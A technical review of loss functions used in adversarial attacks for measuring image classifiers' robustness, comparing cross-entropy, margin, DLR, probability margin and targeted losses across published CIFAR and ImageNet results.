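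### Two bounds on cross-entropy

If the cross-entropy is below log 2, or about 0.69, the true class has a probability above 1/2. The other classes share less than 1/2, so none can have a higher probability and the prediction is correct. If the cross-entropy is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the true class has a probability below 1/K. The K probabilities average 1/K, so at least one other class must have a probability above 1/K and the prediction is wrong.

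Between the two bounds, the loss doesn't determine whether the prediction is correct. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. The prediction is correct if the other nine classes split the remaining 0.7 evenly, at about 0.078 each, but wrong if one of them has all of it.

| Classes | Certainly correct below | Certainly wrong above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
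| 10 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 6.91 |

With two classes the bounds coincide, so the problem needs at least three.

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) compare two outputs close to the bounds. In one, the true class has slightly more than 1/K and every rival has 1/K or slightly less, so the prediction is correct and the loss is just under log K. In the other, the true class has slightly less than 1/2 and a single rival has the rest, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is only just above log 2. If both outputs were within reach, an attack that maximized cross-entropy would select the one with the correct prediction. The attack could therefore fail "even at optimality". The margin loss can't fail in this way, because its global maximum is an adversarial example whenever one exists.

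Robey and colleagues also write that the surrogate can be arbitrarily large while the prediction is correct. For cross-entropy, this is true only if the number of classes can grow. On a ten-class model, any loss above 2.30 means the attack has succeeded.

### A failed attack with the higher loss

Liu and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10 in which two attacks changed the same image within a budget of 8/255, and the one that failed reached the higher cross-entropy. The last two rows of the table follow from the published logits and probabilities.

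| | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| True class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Highest rival | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Other eight classes together | 49.50% | 7.81% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin loss | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Highest rival's probability minus true class's | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The highest rival is the same class in both columns. The failed attack lowered the true class's probability further, but half of the total probability went to eight other classes, none of them close to winning. At the image it produced, the highest rival gets only 29% of the weight that the cross-entropy gradient gives to rivals. None of the probabilities is extreme, so rounding doesn't explain the failure.

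The example shows that cross-entropy gives one failed attack a higher loss than one successful attack. Some other image within the budget may have an even higher loss and be misclassified, so a better optimizer might have succeeded with cross-entropy. In this respect, the example is weaker than the argument of Robey and colleagues.

### How often it happens

To count such cases, Liu and colleagues trained six networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and looked for images on which PGD with cross-entropy failed but C&W, FAB or Jitter succeeded. On the ResNet-18, C&W succeeded on 190 images where PGD failed, yet PGD's final versions of these images had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than C&W's. Across the three networks with published counts, the number of images ranged from 173 to 215, or about 2% if the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Liu and colleagues give a range of 1.5% to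 3%.

These counts are probably too high, because they include every image on which PGD failed and the other attack succeeded. The published loss differences are averages, so PGD may have ended with the lower loss on some of those images, which would be an ordinary failure to raise the loss enough. Some runs may also have reached a misclassified image and then moved back to a correctly classified one. A tester who checks the prediction after every step would count those runs as successes.

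On an adversarially trained ResNet-34, the margin-based C&W attack succeeded on 1.57% of images where PGD failed, and PGD succeeded on 1.84% where C&W failed. Misdirected cross-entropy is therefore a source of error on robust models, but replacing the loss can introduce as many failures as it removes.

### The probability margin loss

Xie and colleagues proposed a loss that compares probabilities instead of logits. If r is the runner-up, the probability margin loss is

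PM = p_r − p_y

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, like the margin loss, but it depends on all the logits through the softmax denominator. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇PM = p_r ∇log p_r − p_y ∇log p_y = p_r ∇log p_r + p_y ∇CE

The term ∇log p_r is the direction of a cross-entropy attack targeted at the runner-up, and ∇CE is the usual untargeted direction. The ordinary margin loss adds these two gradients with equal weights. Here the weights are the two probabilities, which change during the attack.

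Writing d for p_y − p_r, the lead of the true class, gives the weight on each logit gradient:

| Class | Weight in ∇PM |
|---|---|
| True class | −p_y (1 − d) |
| Runner-up | p_r (1 + d) |
| Any other rival i | p_i d |

Every rival except the runner-up therefore has its cross-entropy weight multiplied by d / (1 + d), relative to the runner-up's weight. This factor is close to 1/2 when the model is confident and right, and falls to 0 as the runner-up catches up. The attack starts in a direction between those of cross-entropy and the margin loss, and ends in the direction of the margin loss. At the failed image above, d is 0.10 and the factor is 0.09, so the runner-up would get 82% of the rival weight instead of 29%.

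The probability margin loss can saturate. When p_y approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0, and so do all the weights in the table. The gradient therefore underflows at large logit gaps, as it does for cross-entropy, so this loss should also fail on the model whose logit gaps are in the thousands. Dividing the logits by their gap first would presumably help, but the attack doesn't do this. The gradient also vanishes when the runner-up's probability approaches 1, but by then the attack has succeeded.

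### Tests on 29 robust models

Xie and colleagues attacked 29 of the most robust models on a public leaderboard, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows their average robust accuracies under 100-step PGD.

| Dataset | Models | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.55% | 68.64% | 68.58% | 68.26% |
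| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.14% | 38.36% | 38.21% | 37.74% |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.66% | 56.25% | 55.63% | 54.28% |

The probability margin loss was the strongest of the four on every model. Its lead over the margin loss was largest on ImageNet, which has far more incorrect classes, because the margin loss uses only one of them. Cross-entropy's disadvantage did not grow in the same way, although with 1,000 classes a much wider range of loss values is possible for both correct and wrong predictions. Cross-entropy slightly outperformed the margin loss on three ImageNet models.

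That comparison leaves out MIFPE, the rescaled cross-entropy of Yu and Xu, which appears only in a later table. As a single loss in plain PGD, MIFPE was stronger than the probability margin loss on 28 of the 29 models, leaving robust accuracy 0.3 to 0.8 points lower. On the remaining model, an ImageNet defense that mixes two classifiers, MIFPE left robust accuracy 3.3 points higher.

The full Probability Margin Attack (PMA) adds an opening stage. With the settings used in the main tests, the printed algorithm maximizes −p_y for the first 25 steps and the probability margin for the remaining 75. Maximizing −p_y gives the same signed steps as cross-entropy, so the opening stage is in effect a short cross-entropy attack. On each model, PMA reduced robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than PGD on the probability margin alone. PMA also uses a step size that shrinks within each stage, which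 may account for some of the difference.

The choice of margin matters less in a two-stage attack. An older attack with the same structure but a logit margin came within an average of 0.27 points of PMA on ImageNet, whereas the two margins differed by 1.35 points in plain PGD. PMA also came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models and did slightly better on two of them. On one ImageNet-trained model, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328.

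### A million images without labels

That speed let Xie and colleagues attack five ImageNet models on CC1M, a set of a million captioned web photographs. They made this set by removing broken images, icons and outliers from a larger collection. The photographs have no ImageNet labels, so an attack succeeds if it changes the prediction the model made on the unaltered image. By this measure, the models kept over 59% of their predictions on the ImageNet test set but under 19% on CC1M.

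Xie and colleagues describe this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. The number of images can't explain the gap, since a random sample of CC1M would give nearly the same percentage. A more likely cause is that many web photographs show nothing from an ImageNet class, so the model's predictions for them are weak and easy to overturn. They acknowledge a mismatch between the two datasets in the supplement.

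The test is more useful for comparing attacks. PMA gave values 3.56 to 11.86 points lower than PGD with cross-entropy did. Running AutoAttack on the full set would have taken an estimated several months, so Xie and colleagues ran it on 10,000 of the images, where it was 0.1 to 0.8 points stronger than PMA.

### Sequential Difference Maximization

In *Sequential Difference Maximization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also want the highest rival probability to exceed the true class's, but they don't maximize the difference directly. They argue that lowering one probability while raising another tends to trap the attack in local maxima. Their method, SDM, instead changes the loss on a fixed schedule.

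SDM runs in cycles of five stages. Each stage is a series of ordinary signed PGD steps that all use the same loss. A 500-step attack has four cycles, with 25 steps in each stage. The first stage starts from the unaltered image, and each later stage starts from the last image of the previous one.

Stage 1 maximizes the negative probability loss, −p_y, which again amounts to cross-entropy. Stages 2 to 5 use the directional probability difference ratio, or DPDR. For a correctly classified image, the loss in stage n is

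DPDR = (p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p_(n) + ζ)

where p_(n) is the n-th highest probability, counting the true class, and ζ is 10⁻¹⁰. The full formula also contains a sign and a bias term, which change the denominator after a success so that raising the loss still lowers p_(n). (The 2026 paper prints an extra bias term in the simplified denominator, but the 2025 version agrees with the full formula.)

In stage 2 of SDM, the second-highest probability is that of the runner-up, so the denominator is the constant ζ. In exact arithmetic, stage 2 is therefore PGD on the probability margin loss. The first two stages of SDM use the same sequence of losses as PMA.

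Stages 3, 4 and 5 add something new. If A is the true class's lead over the runner-up, p_y − p_r, and D is the runner-up's lead over the n-th class, p_r − p_(n), then, ignoring ζ,

∇DPDR = (1/D) · ( ∇(p_r − p_y) + (A/D) ∇(p_r − p_(n)) )

The attack still closes the gap to the true class, but it also widens the gap between the runner-up and the n-th class. For the failed image above, A/D is 0.96 in stage 3, so the two aims have nearly equal weight. In the running example, with logits of 8, 5 and 1, the ratio would be about 19 and the second aim would dominate. This may be why lowering the true class's probability first helps.

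The stated purpose of these stages is to raise the runner-up's probability by taking probability from other classes. That can't change the prediction by itself, because if a third class's logit falls and the others stay the same, the probabilities of the runner-up and the true class rise in the same proportion. Any benefit must come from the attack taking a different route through the allowed images.

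Some evidence suggests that more stages help when steps are scarce. Liu and colleagues tested ten-step attacks on eight models, and five stages of two steps beat two stages of five on all of them, by 1.8 to 5.2 points. But the five-stage version uses cross-entropy for only a fifth of its steps instead of half, which could explain part of the gain.

### What SDM was compared with

The main 2026 tests used four forms of adversarial training and 500 steps for each attack. The table shows average success rates on a ResNet-34 at a budget of 8/255. These rates appear to be 100% minus robust accuracy, so a higher number means a stronger attack. Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

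| Dataset | PGD | C&W | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.26% | 52.47% | 50.07% | 54.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.32% | 75.82% | 73.02% | 77.36% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 74.74% | 77.66% | 75.69% | 80.22% |

SDM had the highest success rate against every defense in this comparison. It beat C&W by 1.5 to 2.6 points and APGD by more than four. The "C&W" column may not test the margin loss alone, because Liu and colleagues describe that attack as minimizing the size of the change to the input and say only that they constrained its budget as in PGD.

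Liu and colleagues don't say which loss their APGD baseline used, but it was almost certainly cross-entropy, because APGD is within a point of PGD in all three rows and well behind C&W. The 2025 paper tested APGD-CE and APGD-DLR separately, and APGD-CE again stayed close to PGD. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with MART, an adversarial training method that gives extra weight to misclassified images, PGD succeeded on 45.91% of images, APGD-CE on 46.81%, APGD-DLR on 50.36% and SDM on 52.35%. Cross-entropy is also the default loss for APGD in torchattacks, a common attack library, although Liu and colleagues may have used other code.

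In 2025, SDM's average lead was 2.80 points over APGD-CE but 1.57 over APGD-DLR. Targeted DLR is usually stronger still, but neither paper tests it on its own. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, measured one CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy as 70.28% under APGD-CE, 68.23% under APGD-DLR and 67.29% under targeted DLR. A lead of a few points over APGD-CE could therefore disappear against targeted DLR.

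AutoAttack includes the targeted version, and an appendix to the 2026 paper compares it with SDM on eight CIFAR models. AutoAttack was stronger on six of them and 0.25 points stronger on average, while SDM needed 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate by another 0.41 points. On an ImageNet transformer, AutoAttack reached 70.52% in 112 hours and SDM reached 70.31% in 3 hours. The 2025 paper found SDM slightly stronger than AutoAttack under the maximum norm on four CIFAR-10 defenses, using 1,000 steps and a different network, so neither attack is consistently stronger.

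SDM's advantage also depends on the budget. In Liu and colleagues' table, APGD was ahead in 12 of 24 cases, all at the larger budgets and by at most 0.53 points, although they write that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget they tried. The log K bound may be the reason, because with a large enough budget, maximizing cross-entropy can push the true class's probability below 1/K, where a correct prediction is impossible.

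## Is it better to aim at one wrong class at a time?

Aiming at one wrong class at a time usually finds more adversarial examples on CIFAR and ImageNet models than repeating an untargeted attack from new starting points. The advantage shrinks when the untargeted attack is strong, and on MNIST it often disappears. The amount of computation grows with the number of classes the tester tries, so with 100 or 1,000 classes the tester has to choose a few.

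### Targeted forms of the three losses

The table gives the untargeted losses and their targeted versions for a target class t. The attack maximizes all six.

| Loss | Untargeted | Targeted at class t |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | log p_t |
| Margin | max z_i − z_y | z_t − z_y |
| DLR | (max z_i − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)) | (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2) |

The two cross-entropy losses have opposite signs because an untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class, while a targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target class. In code that minimizes the loss instead of maximizing it, every sign in the table is reversed.

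The targeted margin becomes positive when the target's logit exceeds the true class's. The model is then wrong, even if a third class has the highest logit. Carlini and Wagner instead compared the target's logit with the highest of all the others, because they needed the model to predict the target.

At the start of an attack, targeted cross-entropy has nearly the same gradient as the targeted margin. In the running example, with logits of 8, 5 and 1, targeting the third class gives its logit a weight of 0.999, the true class's −0.952 and the runner-up's −0.047. If all the logits are 40 times as large, single precision rounds these weights to 1, −1 and 0, which is the margin gradient. Large logits therefore reduce the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy to zero, but they don't do this to the targeted gradient at the start of an attack.

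### One run for each wrong class

A tester who wants any misclassification can attack each wrong class in turn and count a success if any run produces any error. In principle this loses nothing, because the order of the two maxima doesn't matter:

max over images of (max over rivals of z_i − z_y) = max over rivals of (max over images of z_i − z_y)

The left side is the highest margin loss within the budget. The right side comes from maximizing each rival's gap separately and keeping the largest.

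Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack aims at one wrong class at a time. Each restart begins at a random point and maximizes z_t − z_y for the next target on the list. With 180 restarts and nine wrong classes, each class gets 20 restarts. To save time, the tester can limit the list to the wrong classes with the highest logits.

Their one-dimensional example, described earlier, shows what the attack gains. With invented numbers, suppose the input can move by any δ between −1 and 1, and the gaps of two rivals to the true class are

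gap of A = −0.5 + 0.4δ
gap of B = −0.5 − 0.8δ

Class A's gap peaks at −0.1, so the model never predicts A. Class B's gap reaches 0.3 at δ = −1, where the model wrongly predicts B. The margin loss uses the larger gap, which is A's to the right of 0 and B's to the left. A run that starts on the right climbs to δ = 1 and fails, so two untargeted restarts succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted targets A in one run, which fails, and B in the other, which succeeds from any start because B's gap rises to the left everywhere.

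In a more extreme version, B's gap is higher only near the far end of the range, and two untargeted restarts succeed 25% of the time. That means a single start succeeds about 13% of the time, so the attack would need 21 restarts for a 95% chance of success.

Gowal and colleagues also generated a million random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes, drawing the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1. Where an adversarial input existed, two untargeted restarts found one 96.16% of the time. They always succeeded if both wrong classes could win within the budget, but only 92.39% of the time if just one could. MultiTargeted always succeeded. Untargeted attacks may be least reliable on good classifiers, the models testers most want to measure, because few wrong classes can win against them within the budget.

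### The theorem and its limits

The theorem applies when the classifier's logits are linear functions of the input throughout the allowed set and that set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A maximum-norm budget gives a convex set. Under these conditions, MultiTargeted always finds an optimal attack if it has at least one restart for each wrong class.

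The difference between two linear logits is also linear, so on a convex set it has no local peak below its highest value. Each targeted run therefore reaches the maximum of its gap, given enough steps, and the largest of these maxima is the maximum of the margin loss. With sign steps, each pixel moves in one direction until it reaches its limit, which takes at most eight steps for a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2.

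The untargeted margin loss is convex because it is the maximum of several linear functions. A convex function can have a separate peak at each corner of the allowed set, and the starting point determines which peak the attack reaches. Cross-entropy is also convex in this case and has the same problem.

In a deep network, the gap to a single class can have several peaks, so even a run with the right target can end on the wrong peak. More restarts per target help, but MultiTargeted must divide its restarts among the targets. Gowal and colleagues constructed two-dimensional cases with a non-convex allowed set where the untargeted margin loss succeeds from more starting points than the targeted runs do, although shifting the input slightly reverses the result.

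They expected targeting to work best on networks that are nearly linear within the budget, so they compared logit gradients at random points around test images. On CIFAR-10 models, most of the gradients lay along a few directions, as they would in a nearly linear model. Two larger MNIST models were less linear, and a small one was in between. The table shows robust accuracies when both attacks used 1,000 steps and 180 restarts in total. The untargeted attack was the best of several tuned versions.

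| Model | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, public adversarially trained model | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| MNIST, second model of the same size | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, small model | 74.13% | 73.56% |
| CIFAR-10, public adversarially trained model | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |

These results fit the expectation, although they cover only five models. With nine times as many restarts, MultiTargeted roughly caught up on the larger MNIST models, at 88.45% and 92.05%. On CIFAR-10, more untargeted restarts had almost no effect, and MultiTargeted with one restart per target did better than hundreds of untargeted restarts.

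On three ImageNet models with a perturbation budget of 16/255, targeting just the top two wrong classes already worked better than an untargeted attack with the same amount of computation. A network with added denoising layers looked more robust than the plain version under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### Targeted DLR

The targeted DLR loss needs a new denominator because the old one can make it constant. If the true class has the highest logit and the target the third-highest, then (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)) is always −1 and has no gradient. Replacing z_(3) with the fourth-highest logit would cause the same problem when the target ranks fourth. Croce and Hein avoid this by using the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. The denominator then depends on three logits and the numerator on only two, so they can't cancel.

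A model with three classes has no fourth-highest logit, so the tester would have to average the second and third instead, or use the targeted margin.

The denominator has an odd effect on low-ranked targets. Suppose we add a fourth class with a logit of −1 to the running example. The denominator is then 8 − (1 − 1)/2 = 8. The table gives the weight on each logit gradient, multiplied by 8.

| Target | Loss | True class | Runner-up | Third class | Fourth class |
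|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | −0.38 | −0.63 | 1 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Third class | −0.88 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| Fourth class | −1.13 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.56 | 0.44 |

When the attack targets the class with the fourth-highest logit, its first step raises the true class's logit. This happens whenever the target's logit is below the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits, so at the start it normally applies to seven of the nine highest-ranked wrong classes. The attack first raises the target above the classes ranked just ahead of it, and starts to lower the true class's logit only once the target reaches third place.

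Xie and colleagues added targeted APGD to PMA, their untargeted two-stage attack, and tested the combination on ten CIFAR-10 models, once with the DLR loss and once with the margin loss. Robust accuracy differed by at most 0.05 points between the two versions on every model. The choice between these losses therefore seems to matter little once the tester has fixed the target class, at least in this combination.

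### Nine targets against five restarts

Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts of APGD-DLR with one targeted run at each of the nine highest-ranked wrong classes to decide which version belonged in AutoAttack. The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, including six under a Euclidean budget. Compared with the untargeted attack, the median drop in robust accuracy was about 2.5 percentage points, and the largest was 12.48 points, from 48.41% to 35.93% on a CIFAR-10 model.

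On the one exception, the untargeted attack left 31.27% accuracy and the targeted attack 32.34%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.44%. Masked gradients probably weakened both versions of the attack on that model. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine models, by up to 1.41 percentage points, and tied with the targeted attack on one. This agrees with the MNIST results of Gowal and colleagues.

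The comparison somewhat favors targeting because the targeted attack gets nine runs of 100 steps and the untargeted attack gets five, although extra untargeted restarts had stopped helping on the CIFAR-10 models that Gowal and colleagues tested. A bigger problem is that untargeted APGD-DLR is sometimes a weak baseline. On the model with the 12-point gap, the untargeted version of FAB left 38.88% accuracy, less than three points above targeted APGD. Most of that gap therefore reflects a weakness of untargeted APGD-DLR, not of untargeted attacks in general.

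Targeted attacks add less when the untargeted attack is already strong. When Xie and colleagues added targeted APGD with the DLR loss to PMA, robust accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.23 percentage points on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models and by 0.52 on the other. But of the 16 attacks they tried adding, the targeted versions of APGD helped most. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe an untargeted APGD that is almost as effective as the targeted one and needs little computation.

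The name "AutoAttack" can mislead, because *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) uses it for a set with untargeted APGD-DLR and FAB, and calls the set that Croce and Hein recommend "Targeted AutoAttack".

### Choosing a few targets

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. On ImageNet there are 999, and attacking each for 100 steps would take 99,900 steps per image instead of 900. (For FAB, targeting saves work. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which Croce and Hein call prohibitive for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.)

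AutoAttack picks the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. But a class with a low logit may be easier to reach if its logit rises quickly. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by

(z_y − z_i) / |∇z_i − ∇z_y|

The numerator is the gap the attack has to close, and the denominator is how fast the attack can close it. In the running example, suppose the gradient of the gap has length 0.1 for the runner-up and 0.5 for the third class. The scores are 3/0.1 = 30 and 7/0.5 = 14, so MALT would try the third class first.

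For a linear classifier, this score is exactly the Euclidean distance to the boundary with class i. The experiments used the maximum norm, under which the exact distance has the sum of the absolute slopes in the denominator. Using that distance could rank the classes differently.

MALT computes the score for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs targeted APGD with the DLR loss on the nine with the best scores. On nine CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, it gave robust accuracies between 0 and 0.07 points lower than AutoAttack. Some of its additional successes targeted classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. Scoring all 1,000 classes on one ImageNet model gave the same robust accuracy as scoring 100.

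Melamed and colleagues found MALT about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. Most of the speed-up comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other attacks rather than from the new ranking. By their count, AutoAttack makes 9,727 passes through the network for an image that resists every attack, but only 1,800 of those are in targeted APGD. MALT makes 1,900. In Croce and Hein's results, targeted APGD alone came within 0.1 points of the full AutoAttack on both CIFAR-100 models and on the ImageNet model with a maximum-norm budget. The nine wrong classes with the highest logits are therefore good targets for nearly all images, and better targeting makes the attack succeed on a few of the rest.

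Another approach is to choose the target during the attack. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) runs an untargeted attack briefly, then commits to whichever wrong class is leading. Tariolle and Yger tested this on black-box attacks, which use the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. On 100 ImageNet images and an ordinary ResNet-50, committing to a target raised the success rate of Square Attack with cross-entropy from 81% to 94%. A random target lowered it to 53%. In a further test, targeting the runner-up class on the original image worked as well as the standard version of the method, and both had a 96% success rate.

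With the margin loss, Square Attack succeeded on 98.7% of images whether or not it committed to a target class. Tariolle and Yger conclude that committing to a target adds a push toward one particular wrong class, which cross-entropy lacks and the margin loss already has. Committing also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained models, though they used only 50 images there. This doesn't contradict the white-box results, because MultiTargeted and targeted APGD gain by trying several classes, whereas this method stays with one.

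### After the attack reaches its target

The gradient of targeted cross-entropy fades once the model predicts the target, as Ozbulak and colleagues describe. With two classes, its total weight is about 0.0025 when the target's logit leads by 6 and 0.00005 when it leads by 10. The fading doesn't affect robust accuracy, but an attacker who wants a second, unseen model to predict the same target needs a larger lead, because the second model's decision boundaries are in different places.

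Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 images during targeted attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes grew quickly and then stopped growing, after which the highest logits fell together. When the attack maximized the target's logit alone, the lead kept growing. The success rate of transfer to a DenseNet-121 followed the same pattern, rising between 100 and 300 steps by only 2.5 points with cross-entropy but by 7.8 points with the target's logit.

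Smaller gradients can't fully explain this, because the attack used sign steps, which ignore gradient size. Gradient size may still matter through momentum. If the attack adds up raw gradients from successive steps, the large early ones outweigh the tiny later ones, and the image keeps moving in an outdated direction. How the loss divides weight among the other classes may matter too.

The choice of target had a large effect on transfer. The table shows success rates on the DenseNet-121 by the target's rank among the 1,000 classes.

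| Target's rank | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | Cross-entropy, logits divided by top-two gap | Target's logit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 77.4% | 91.3% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| 10th | 58.6% | 88.7% | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| 200th | 26.9% | 77.1% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| 1,000th | 7.0% | 58.8% | 23.0% | 52.4% |

Ordinary cross-entropy is usable for transfer attacks only when the target is already a likely class. Dividing the logits by the gap between the top two helps whatever the target's rank and needs no tuning, but for unlikely targets it works much less well than dividing them by a fixed value of 5.

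## How large are the differences when losses are compared fairly?

On adversarially trained models, changing only the loss usually changes the measured robust accuracy by a few percentage points or less, and no single loss is strongest in every case. Much larger differences come from a few unusual defenses or from tests that changed something besides the loss.

### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison of losses uses the same optimizer, step size, number of steps, starting points, restarts, targets and rule for choosing which image to keep. These settings can matter more than the loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses, including an ensemble of small CIFAR-10 networks with a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling PGD's step size lowered this to 26%, raising the number of steps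 to 250 lowered it to 10%, and running the attack three times lowered it to 7%.

The number of targets can change which loss looks stronger. When Croce and Hein gave cross-entropy and DLR five untargeted runs each on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy further, to 51.52% compared with 52.65% for DLR. The order reverses with AutoAttack's settings, which run APGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with targeted DLR. Robust accuracy was then 51.72% with cross-entropy and 49.32% with targeted DLR.

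The rule for choosing which image an attack returns can put cross-entropy at a disadvantage. APGD, as described in its paper, returns the image with the highest loss. The sign of the margin loss or DLR shows whether the model is wrong, so with either loss the returned image is misclassified if any image in the run was. With cross-entropy, the highest-loss image may be correctly classified even when another image in the run was misclassified, so the rule can discard a success. Keeping the first misclassified image avoids this problem.

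Step size is harder to settle, because a step that suits one loss may not suit another. Testers can try several sizes with each loss or use APGD. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) instead describes tuning each attack at the largest possible budget until robust accuracy reached 0%, then using the same settings at smaller budgets. On one ballot classifier, APGD with cross-entropy never reduced robust accuracy to 0% despite extensive tuning, so the researchers switched to the margin loss.

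Attacks compared under matched settings may still differ in more than their loss. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) runs APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) with 50 steps, one restart and the same perturbation limits. The two APGD attacks differ only in their loss, but PMA also has its own schedule of stages and step sizes.

### A difference caused by a missing sign

Another of the thirteen defenses tries to detect adversarial images. Its developers reported that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss, at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues write that these losses typically differ by a few points or less, so they inspected the code. The attack added the gradient itself to the image, without taking its sign or normalizing it. (The developers said they had intended this.)

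When an attack uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, the size of the gradient determines the size of the step. The cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y, so the steps are tiny when p_y, the probability of the correct class, is close to 1. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the gradient's size is often 10⁻⁵ or less on such images, but can reach 1 when the top two classes are almost tied. The size of the margin gradient usually varies by at most a factor of ten.

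A simple case shows how much this slows the attack. Suppose a classifier has two classes and its logits are linear functions of the image. Let g be the true class's lead, and let c be the amount by which one small, unsigned step on the margin loss reduces it. With two classes, 1 − p_y equals 1/(1 + exp(g)), so a step on cross-entropy reduces the lead by only c/(1 + exp(g)). Adding up the steps needed to bring the lead to zero gives

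margin loss: g / c
cross-entropy: about (g + exp(g) − 1) / c

| Initial lead in logits | Cross-entropy steps for each margin step |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 68 |
| 12 | about 13,600 |

If the attack used the sign of the gradient, the two losses would produce exactly the same steps on this classifier. The reported gap is therefore weak evidence about which loss is better for ordinary PGD.

### Three losses on 43 models

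Croce and Hein ran the largest controlled comparison of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. They used 43 models trained to resist attacks under the maximum norm: 31 for CIFAR-10, two for CIFAR-100, nine for MNIST and one for ImageNet. For each loss, they ran PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes (a tenth, a quarter and twice the budget), and then APGD. Every attack was untargeted, with 100 steps and five restarts.

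The table gives averages over all 43 models. Its first row is for the version of PGD that most often produced the lowest robust accuracy.

| | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step of a quarter of the budget | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |
| Models on which APGD beat all six versions of PGD | 32 | 37 | 35 |

On average, replacing cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by four to five and a half points, while replacing this version of PGD with APGD lowered it by one or two. DLR led the margin loss by 0.93 points under APGD but had no lead under PGD.

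Croce and Hein also compared the lowest robust accuracy that each loss reached across all seven attacks. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. They conclude that the two losses are comparable but that DLR's failures are less severe.

### Why the averages mislead

The average gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss comes almost entirely from a few defenses. With the version of PGD in the table above, the gap exceeds four points on seven models.

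| Models | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with a gap above four points | 68.25% | 42.97% | 42.96% |
| Other 36 | 52.24% | 51.87% | 51.93% |
| All 43 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |

Sorting the models by the gap itself makes the contrast as large as possible, but the seven are also alike in that none comes from ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy. They include both models from Atzmon and colleagues and the defense whose accuracy fell from 89.48% to 0.49% in the AutoAttack tests.

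On the other 36 models, the average gap between the margin loss and cross-entropy is 0.37 points. The margin loss leads by at most 3.3 points and cross-entropy by at most 1.3. Across all 43 models, cross-entropy is stronger on 17. One of these is the well-known public adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy was 44.81% under attack with cross-entropy, 45.77% with the margin loss and 46.30% with DLR.

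Results for the margin loss and DLR are similarly split across models. In the same PGD runs, the margin loss was stronger on 37 models and DLR on five, with one tie. Their averages were still almost equal because DLR was far ahead on some of those five, by as much as 17 points. Under APGD, DLR had the better average only because of the same five models. On the other 38, the margin loss was ahead by about 0.6 points on average. DLR is therefore the safer single loss for an unfamiliar defense, but the margin loss is usually slightly better on an ordinary robust model.

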